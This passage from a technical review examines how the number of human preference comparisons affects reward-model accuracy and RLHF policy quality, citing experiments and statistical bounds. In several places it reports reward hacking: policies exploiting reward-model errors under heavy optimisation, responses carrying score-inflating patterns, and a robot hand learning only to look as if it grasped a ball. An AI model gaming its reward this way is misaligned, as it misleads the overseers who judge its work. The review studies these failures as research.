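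Despite the size of the dataset, the final accuracy looks poor. Meta's reward model for helpfulness chose the right response in only 63.2% of its own test pairs. Labellers had also rated how much better the chosen response was, and accuracy depended strongly on that rating:

| Labeller's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
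| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the pairs in the bottom category, people's own choices are close to random, so no amount of data will raise accuracy much. Accuracy has more room to improve in the top row, where the labeller saw a significant difference and the helpfulness model still got nearly one in five pairs wrong. Some of the labels on those pairs will be one person's strong opinion or a mistake, but probably not all. The researchers considered accuracy on these clear cases the most important for improving the chat model.

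Test pairs also get harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses had high scores. Good responses take more skill to tell apart, were rarer in the training data, and tend to have similar scores. A team that keeps collecting labels on increasingly good responses could therefore see flat accuracy on its newest data even while the reward model improves.

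Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the same accuracy that Anthropic's formula gives for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. Meta used a million more labels, but its labellers followed their own guidelines and mostly judged Meta's models, so its data differed in kind from Anthropic's. The two companies may also have tested on different sets of pairs. The matching accuracy therefore doesn't show that the extra labels added nothing.

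Among the five projects, only the story continuations in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* seem to have stopped improving with more labels. They were hardly better with 20,000 labels than with 5,000, but were worse with fewer than 5,000. The paper does not report reward model accuracy, which may have kept improving. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy ended up at a set KL divergence from the original model, 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for cheerful stories and 6 for descriptive ones, which limited how much a better reward model could change the writing.

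A side experiment suggests that the plateau depends on how exact the target is. The researchers replaced the human labellers with a program that rated how positive a text was. Training then needed between 20,000 and 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as training directly on the program's ratings. People judging cheerfulness may not notice the small improvements that later labels bring.

The same project's results for summaries do not form a curve at all. The researchers trained one policy each with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels and had people compare the outputs:

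| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels preferred to 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 labels preferred to 15,000 | 79% | 47% |

For Reddit posts, 30,000 labels gave the best results, followed by 60,000 and then 15,000. For news, the order was reversed. Each percentage comes from 1,024 samples with three labellers voting on each, so its standard error is about 1.5 points, and most of these differences are far too large to be errors in the evaluation. Random variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The researchers observed that runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

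ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, gave mixed results. On Reddit posts, the average score rose from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 as the number of labels doubled and doubled again. On news, it fell from 29.6 to 27.0, then rose to 28.7. The researchers wrote that both datasets showed significant returns up to 60,000 labels, but the news model with the fewest labels had the highest ROUGE score of the three.

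All five projects date from 2023 or earlier, and the gain per doubling could differ for current models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a large reward model in place of human labellers and covers a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, or about nine doublings. It measures the highest gold reward that best-of-N reaches with each reward model. A curve based on the logarithm of the dataset size explained 99.0% of the variation, and one based on the square root of that logarithm explained 99.2%. On the second curve, each doubling adds slightly less than the one before, and the last adds about three quarters as much as the first.

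Experiments with human labels are much too small to reveal a slowdown that gradual. If the accuracy of OpenAI's summary models had followed the square-root curve from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, the three doublings would have added about 1.14, 1.10 and 1.06 points. The first and last gains differ by only 0.08 points, and measuring accuracy to within that margin would take a test set of more than 300,000 comparisons, about five times the size of the entire dataset.

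## Whether more reward model data improves the final model

Validation accuracy can't show whether a better reward model produces a better policy, because it is measured on comparisons much like the ones in the training set. During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses keep changing, and some score highly only because of errors in the reward model. An error that affects one response in a thousand hardly changes validation accuracy, but if those responses get the top scores, the policy learns to write them.

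Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model wrote many answers, and a small reward model picked the best. From ten answers, it picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge, although the gold reward was −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which earned a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers relied on averages over many questions.

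Some of the gap between the two scores is ordinary noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. If a response scores above average, its true reward is above average too, but only by this fraction of the difference:

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the error)

If the reward model's error has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a response that scores 2 points above average is about 1.6 points better than average, so about 80% of the measured difference is real. More labels should shrink the error and bring that percentage closer to 100%.

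Noise of this kind can't explain why heavy optimisation makes responses worse, because the true reward would still rise whenever the score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

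### Optimising against a simulated annotator

The simulated annotator in these experiments was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of responses that the policy had written to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred. The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10,000 for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on some or all of the rest. Then they optimised the policy against each one, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

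In both cases the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Roughly, α is the benefit of optimisation at the start and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the reward model.

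For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1 and comes at about 150 samples per prompt. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and comes at about 1,400 samples. A better reward model can therefore improve the best achievable result and let a developer optimise harder before quality drops. Under these formulas, best-of-N loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

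The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it against new results for up to 60,000.

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* tested every combination of dataset size and reward model size with best-of-N, but with reinforcement learning it varied the data for only one reward model, with 12 million parameters. More comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. This is direct evidence that more labels improve the final result, though the labels came from a model. The coefficients of the fitted gold reward curves, α and β, changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the experiment gives no simple rule for the gain from each doubling of the data. The square-root curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* is a later attempt at such a rule.

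A stronger KL penalty did not make up for a lack of labels. It had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

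### The threshold at about 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. Averaged across sizes, the loss after training on 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, which means the reward models typically gave the preferred response a 50.4% chance. After 8,000 comparisons, the loss was 0.655 and the typical chance was 52%. The gold reward after best-of-N was substantially higher with 8,000 comparisons, even though 52% is still close to chance.

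To test whether the reward models just needed more training steps, the researchers trained them on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many steps as one pass through 8,000. The repetition left the gold reward unchanged, so the improvement came from having more distinct comparisons. This may not hold for larger datasets or newer models. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list the 18 best reward models they trained, and eight of those were trained on their data twice.

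The larger reward models improved faster once past the threshold, so it is surprising that they did not pass it much earlier than the smaller ones. Gao and colleagues mention that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and could be an artefact of their setup.

If the threshold applied to people, it would seriously hinder training a separate reward model for each user from scratch, because a user who made one comparison a day would need five and a half years to reach it.

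People's labels may have a higher threshold. The simulated annotator never chose at random, even between two nearly equal responses, whereas people make mistakes and disagree. Suppose a labeller picks the generally preferred response 84% of the time, which is consistent with how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed. The 16% of labels that favour the other response cancel out another 16%, leaving 68% of the signal. Averaging out the noise then takes roughly 2.2 times as many labels (1/0.68²). The simulated annotator was also a GPT-3 model, like the reward models learning from it, so its preferences may have been easier to learn than a person's.

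The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is best treated as specific to one experiment, since other differences could lower it. Both responses in each pair came from the same policy, so many pairs were probably close in quality, and a reward model should learn faster from pairs with a clear winner. Some preferences are also simpler to learn. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to run with 700 human comparisons, though their reward model judged movement, not text. The square-root formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also fits results from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes a sharp threshold at 2,000 less likely to be a general rule.

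Simulated labels also leave out cases where people's choices don't match what they want. In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. More labels from people fooled in the same way would only reinforce this behavior.

### Whether equal validation loss means equal robustness

A small reward model trained on many labels can reach the same validation loss as a large one trained on few. Gao and colleagues suspected that two such models would be equally robust to optimisation. If so, a team could judge its reward model by validation loss alone and add either labels or parameters, whichever lowered the loss more cheaply.

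They tested this by comparing each reward model's validation loss with the gold reward of the response it picked from 1,000 samples, and found "some weak evidence" for the idea. However, they tested only best-of-N. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce responses unlike the original ones used to measure validation loss, which makes that loss less relevant.

### Adding prompts without adding labels

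Two large experiments found that adding unlabelled prompts to the reinforcement learning stage soon stops improving the policy. This limits how much more a developer can get out of a fixed set of labels by adding prompts.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, varying the size of the policy and reward model, the training data and the number of responses per prompt. They collected over 200,000 prompts and trained policies on them with PPO. The reward kept rising, but scores on maths and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

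Sampling more responses per prompt helped, mostly when the number rose from one to four. With four responses, a reward model with 9 billion parameters raised the policy's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and one with 32 billion raised it to 53.5. With 16 responses, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, respectively. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9 points for one with 200 billion.

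The larger reward model helped with some tasks, but the smaller one gave clearly better results on AlignBench, a test of how well models respond to requests in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the larger one overfitted to noise in the preference data. If they are right, a larger reward model needs more or cleaner labels before its size helps it judge ordinary conversation.

Hou and colleagues also varied the amount of reward model data, using 11,000 maths questions with solutions labelled as right or wrong. In one series they used every question and increased the number of solutions for each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and went from an eighth of the questions to all of them. Both series ranged from 55,000 to 440,000 labelled solutions. The reward models got better at picking correct solutions in both, but for the same number of labels, more questions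 worked better than more solutions per question. The improvement from adding questions was nearly linear, with no sign of the early plateau seen in the policies.

That result is encouraging for collecting more data, but it has two limits. First, maths solutions are objectively right or wrong, so their labels contain much less disagreement than human preferences do. Second, the team measured the improvement only with best-of-N. In their other experiments, policy training gained far less from the same reward models than best-of-N did, so a trained policy might have received only part of the benefit.

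In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing one million and found no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the scores for the new prompts. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

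They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, about 500,000, and trained on those together with the original million. For their larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the average on a difficult test set from 34.0 to 35.1. In tests with the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

How long training kept helping depended on where the reward came from:

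| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program that checks the answer, such as a code test | Still improving at the end of training |
| A model that compares the response with a known correct answer | About step 2,800 |
| A Bradley-Terry reward model, or a comparison with a response that one selected | About step 2,100 |

The policy could evidently still learn after step 2,100, since it kept improving at tasks with a reliable check. This suggests that the reward model was limiting training, though the comparison is imperfect because the kinds of task also differ. Hou and colleagues likewise name inaccurate rewards as a likely cause of their plateau. Neither team varied the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, so the early plateau in policy training is not evidence that more comparisons would be useless. More comparisons might let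 the policy keep improving.

### How well accuracy predicts the final model

Reward model accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on their benchmark, where the reward model usually has to find the one good response among four, so guessing gets 25%. They then had each reward model choose from 16 responses to each question in seven other tests, on subjects such as maths, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

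The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with 8 billion parameters, which started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with similar data, as long as they matched the policy. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different branch of the model family or was trained on a different collection of prompts, even for some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores.

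Once a reward model is accurate enough, a few more percentage points of accuracy may make no visible difference to a policy trained with PPO. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy from each set of runs. A developer would get similar results by testing the policy often enough to stop training at the right moment. Without such frequent tests, a developer would still benefit from a reward model that tolerates longer training.

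*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that ranks ten responses correctly but scores them 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and so on is 100% accurate, yet the policy gets almost the same reward whichever response it writes, so it hardly changes.

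Reward variance is the spread of scores across the policy's own likely responses. The time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes that limit ten times longer. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

To test this, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, using another reward model as the simulated annotator. They trained five of the six on the same prompts but with different proportions of on-policy data, meaning pairs of responses from the policy itself. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The sixth reward model used the simulated annotator's own scores, squeezed closer together without changing their order.

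| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and accuracy on UltraFeedback had one of −0.51. These negative figures depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow to learn from. They acknowledge that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

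The five ordinary reward models are more relevant to a team collecting labels. Ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own responses gives the same order as ranking them by reward variance, while ranking them by accuracy on UltraFeedback almost reverses that order. The reward model with the best UltraFeedback accuracy, 76.2%, was right on only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was used to train. A team that tests its reward model on old or borrowed comparisons could therefore conclude that new labels are helping when they are not, or the reverse.

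The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. A less accurate reward model with high variance can produce quick gains at first, but the gold reward levels off sooner and may then fall. The best reward model also depends on the policy. In a test of four public reward models on several policies, none gave the best result for every policy.

All of these results rely on automatic tests or simulated annotators. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the final models. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each reward model's scores into a set of comparisons, then used DPO to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

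A model's ranking correlated most strongly, at 0.77, with how accurately its reward model predicted earlier visitors' choices. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many possible predictors, which tends to inflate the highest correlation. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, correlated negatively with the rankings. RewardBench relied more on specially constructed examples, whereas the Chatbot Arena comparisons came from ordinary use. The researchers caution that their findings cover one starting model, and that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model than DPO does.

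Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. The best one raised its rating from 1178 to 1216, which means people would prefer the new version about 55% of the time. That reward model had 70 billion parameters and matched visitors' choices in 66.6% of comparisons, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters matched them in 64.6%. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, a two-point gain in accuracy required nearly four times as many labels. The comparison is only rough, because the two-point gain here came with a larger reward model. The policies trained with the larger and smaller versions were rated 1216 and 1209. With that difference, people would choose the better policy 51% of the time, and about 2,000 votes per model were too few to tell the two apart.

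## What statistical theory predicts about data needs

Experiments with human labels cover too narrow a range of dataset sizes to establish how performance scales with data, so any forecast beyond that range rests on assumptions. Results in statistical theory are proved from explicit assumptions about rewards and choices. They show that ten times as many comparisons can cut the error in a learned reward by more than two thirds, yet the improvement in the policy's responses may grow by only about a tenth.

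### Learning weights on known features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

The theory assumes that the features φ are known and fixed, so only the weights θ have to be learned. In a language model, the features are the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The theory therefore applies to freezing the whole model and training only the new layer that produces the score. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 2,048 such features.

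Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the developer picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The error is then at most about

(C / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant that the theory does not specify. γ depends on how predictable people's choices are. "Error" is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the score gap between two responses, taken over the pairs in the dataset.

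The square root arises because the error of an average of m noisy observations shrinks as 1/√m. With n comparisons to estimate d weights, each weight gets the equivalent of about n/d observations, so its error scales as √(d/n).

For example, with 2,048 features, C/γ equal to 1 and δ ignored, the error is about 0.32 after 20,480 comparisons. Halving it to 0.16 takes four times as many comparisons, 81,920, and halving it again takes 327,680. A model with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same error.

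The theory predicts that each doubling of the data cuts the remaining error by 29%, so each doubling removes less error than the one before. In this example, the first doubling removes 0.09 and the second removes 0.07.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse rankings of several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, still leads to the right weights. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking at once gives a smaller error when there are many rankings, so the InstructGPT method doesn't use all the information in its labels.

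### Why near-certain choices carry little information

A label barely changes the reward model's weights if the model can already predict it. Statisticians measure this effect with Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large dataset can estimate the weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the information from one comparison as the product of two quantities. The first depends on how much the two responses' features differ, and the second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer response A to response B.

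| True score gap | Chance of preferring the better response | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one coin-toss pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.214 | 1.2 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.160 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

The last column assumes that the two responses differ in their features by the same amount in every pair. Two almost identical responses also have a p of 50%, but comparing them provides almost no information. The most informative pairs have very different responses that people like about equally. Shen, Sun and Ton compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result says little about how good either player is.

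In Zhu and colleagues' bound, γ is the value of p(1 − p) for a very one-sided pair, whose score gap is set by the limits they assume on features and weights. The error bound is divided by γ, which makes it pessimistic about such data. If the relevant gap is 3 instead of 0, the guarantee requires about 31 times as many comparisons, whereas the table suggests at most 5.5 times as many.

Pairs in which people strongly favor one response are bad for estimating reward weights but easy to rank. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that an error in the learned score gap reverses a pair's ranking only if it is larger than the true gap. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues similarly that a policy can choose the right response despite an imperfect reward estimate when people's preferences are clear.

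*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) turns this into a lower limit on accuracy. If E is the typical error in a score gap, then for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − E²/k²

Accuracy here means agreement with the true order of the responses, so label noise doesn't lower it. If 80% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the error is 0.2, accuracy is at least 64%. Quadrupling the data halves the error and raises this guarantee to 76%, and quadrupling it again raises the guarantee to 79%. Further improvement has to come from the 20% of pairs with smaller gaps, which require a much smaller error.

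The size of E depends partly on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If the members of two chess clubs never play outside their own club, more games would make the ratings within each club more precise but would never show which club is stronger. A preference dataset has the same problem if nothing in it links one group of responses to another.

### Coverage

The √(d/n) bound applies to the average error over pairs like those in the dataset, so it gives no guarantee for responses that differ in other ways. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, no number of these comparisons can show how much people care about length. Coverage is how much the paired responses in a dataset differ in the features that matter for the responses the policy might write.

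Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at most the reward error multiplied by a coverage factor. The factor is small if the dataset has many pairs that vary along the features of the best responses, and grows without limit as such pairs disappear. They also prove that, for a given coverage factor, no method can reduce the shortfall faster than √(d/n) on the hardest problems.

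That guarantee requires a cautious policy. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, with only four possible responses, a policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when a response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. It gets a high score, and thousands of labels on other responses do not lower it. Zhu and colleagues instead give each response the lowest score that the data plausibly allow, which penalises rarely compared responses. With this change, the shortfall in their example shrinks as 1/√n.

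They see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments a stronger penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, get a better rate by including the KL penalty in the objective. To come within ε of the best penalised reward, their method needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, so halving the shortfall takes twice the data instead of four times. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward moves the policy only slightly away from the optimum, where the penalised reward is nearly flat. The shortfall therefore depends on the square of the reward error, and an error of order √(d/n) gives a shortfall of order d/n.

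Their bound also requires more comparisons when the dataset covers the starting model's responses poorly. It depends on the ratio between how often the model produces a pair of responses and how often that pair appears in the dataset, taking the largest ratio across all pairs. If a certain response makes up 10% of the model's output but only 1% of each side of the dataset, the ratio for a pair of such responses is 100, and the bound requires at least 100 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect coverage.

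Bounds like this are useful for showing how data needs scale, but not for estimating totals. The number of comparisons in Wu and colleagues' theorem grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.05, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁹ comparisons, although thousands are enough in real projects.

### How many features matter

Reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so their effective number of features must be far smaller than their number of parameters. If every parameter counted as a feature, a model with 6 billion parameters would need billions of comparisons. Presumably pretraining has already produced features that make quality easy to predict.

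People's preferences may depend on only a few of those features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case where only k of the d weights differ from zero and the developer doesn't know which. The best possible squared error then falls from a multiple of d/n to a multiple of

(k/n) × log(d/k)

The logarithm accounts for the extra comparisons needed to find which features matter. If only 100 of 2,048 features matter, the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of about 7, ignoring differences in the constants. The same reasoning would apply to one person's preferences if a short list of weights could describe them.

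To test the idea, Yao and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only its scoring layer on human comparisons, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. When they trained the whole model instead, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points, probably because full training can already reshape the features to suit the task.

The penalised scoring layer used about 4.5% of the features (roughly 90) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 150) with 3,200. Results on a second dataset were almost the same. Because the count rose with the data, the experiment doesn't show that preferences depend on a fixed small set of features. More labels may let a model detect weaker influences.

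This could explain why the simple theory fits the accuracy experiments badly. With fixed features, a small score error reverses only pairs that are nearly tied. Such pairs are rare, and people's labels on them are close to random, so reversing them barely lowers accuracy. A rough calculation suggests that the lost accuracy shrinks with the square of the error, so each doubling of the data would halve the loss. Stiennon and colleagues reported a steady gain of 1.1 points per doubling, which adds up to 3.3 points between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Under the fixed-feature theory, those three doublings would instead have added about 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5 points. Noise in the test could hide part of that difference. But if a reward model keeps learning new useful features as its data grows, its accuracy can keep rising for longer than the theory predicts.

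### How much selection can gain

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias at MIT study how much a policy's responses can improve, given a number of comparisons and a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. They leave aside the accuracy of the reward.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random subset of the pool suitable as answers. Labellers have compared some pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards. The policy sees the labels and the prompt, then picks a suitable response. Its average gain Δ over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

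Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | Standard deviation of the true reward across responses |
| K | Largest KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point |
| M | Number of comparisons |
| p | Chance that a given response in the pool suits the prompt |
| log | Natural logarithm |

The proof has two steps, one for each quantity inside the brackets, starting with the KL limit. Under a normal distribution, the chance that a response lies t standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). A KL divergence of K allows a policy to concentrate on outcomes that originally had a probability of about e^(−K). Setting these probabilities equal gives t = √(2K), so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K).

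The second step is to count responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the top response among the 2pM suitable ones. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), and the extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two.

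A round-robin tournament achieves at least about 71% of the upper limit on gain when the dataset and KL budget are large. With 50,000 comparisons, a developer could pick 316 responses, compare every pair once and rank the responses by their number of wins. The result has the same form when labels are noisy, because counting wins against hundreds of opponents averages out the noise. However, the tournament then needs more comparisons to work this well.

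The gain grows very slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. √(ln M) rises by 0.37, from 2.92 to 3.29, between 5,000 and 50,000 comparisons, and by 0.33 between 50,000 and 500,000. The second tenfold increase takes 450,000 more labels, compared with 45,000 for the first, and adds about nine tenths as much.

The formula also suggests how far to optimise the policy. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors. If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, 50,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.9, which best-of-N reaches with roughly 2,700 samples. With ten times as many comparisons, best-of-N could use about ten times as many samples. Nobody knows p, which loosely represents how well labels on one prompt carry over to another.

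### Testing the predicted curve

To test the formula, the MIT researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts were mostly on programming, mathematics and general questions from Chatbot Arena users. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 pairs and the full set. Each smaller model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

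They fitted four curves to the peak gold rewards of ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out the last two. If the gain grew with √M, a quarter of the largest dataset would produce less than half of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The same quarter produces about 80% of it on the √(log M) curve.

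The evidence can't separate the top two curves, log M and √(log M), at this model size. If both start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With random errors added to about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger reward models, by a statistically significant margin. The choice makes little difference to planning. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 74% of the rise seen so far under log M, and 59% under √(log M).

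The good fit supports the theory less than it seems to. In the theory, labels give no information about responses outside the dataset, yet every response in the test was new. The reward models must have generalised from features of the text, which the theory accounts for only through p. The theory's square root also depends on how quickly the upper tail of the normal distribution thins out. If the tail thinned more slowly, as in an exponential distribution, the best of many draws would grow with log M rather than its square root. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true rewards for four sample prompts were all skewed towards low values, so they were only roughly normal.

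The datasets also grow only by adding prompts, each with 300 labelled pairs, from two prompts in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore shows the value of more prompts. Adding more pairs per prompt would probably help less, as it did when Hou and colleagues varied the two separately on maths problems.

All the labels came from a model, and the researchers did not train a policy. They used best-of-N and a second method that reweights the same sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both gave similar curves, but neither can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write. The researchers also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer working with human labels would not have. They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

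### How both theories can be right

Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the learned reward, while the MIT researchers measure how much better the chosen responses are. A reward model can become far more accurate without much improving the responses chosen with it.

Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error of size √(d/n), with 2,048 features. The table gives the average true reward of the response it picks from 16:

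| Comparisons | Error in the reward | Average reward of the best of 16 | √(ln M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 2.92 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 3.29 |
| 500,000 | 0.06 | 1.76 | 3.62 |

A perfect reward model would average 1.77, so the last 450,000 comparisons cut the error by two thirds but raise the average by only 0.03. With so few candidates, the reward model already picks the best one, or one nearly as good, almost every time.

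A developer has to choose from more responses to benefit from more accurate scores, but the gains shrink as the number of responses grows. With a perfect reward model, the chosen response scores 2.51 on average when there are 100 to choose from, 3.24 when there are 1,000, and 3.85 when there are 10,000. Very good responses are rare, so each further improvement takes many more candidates, and scoring those candidates reliably takes more comparisons.

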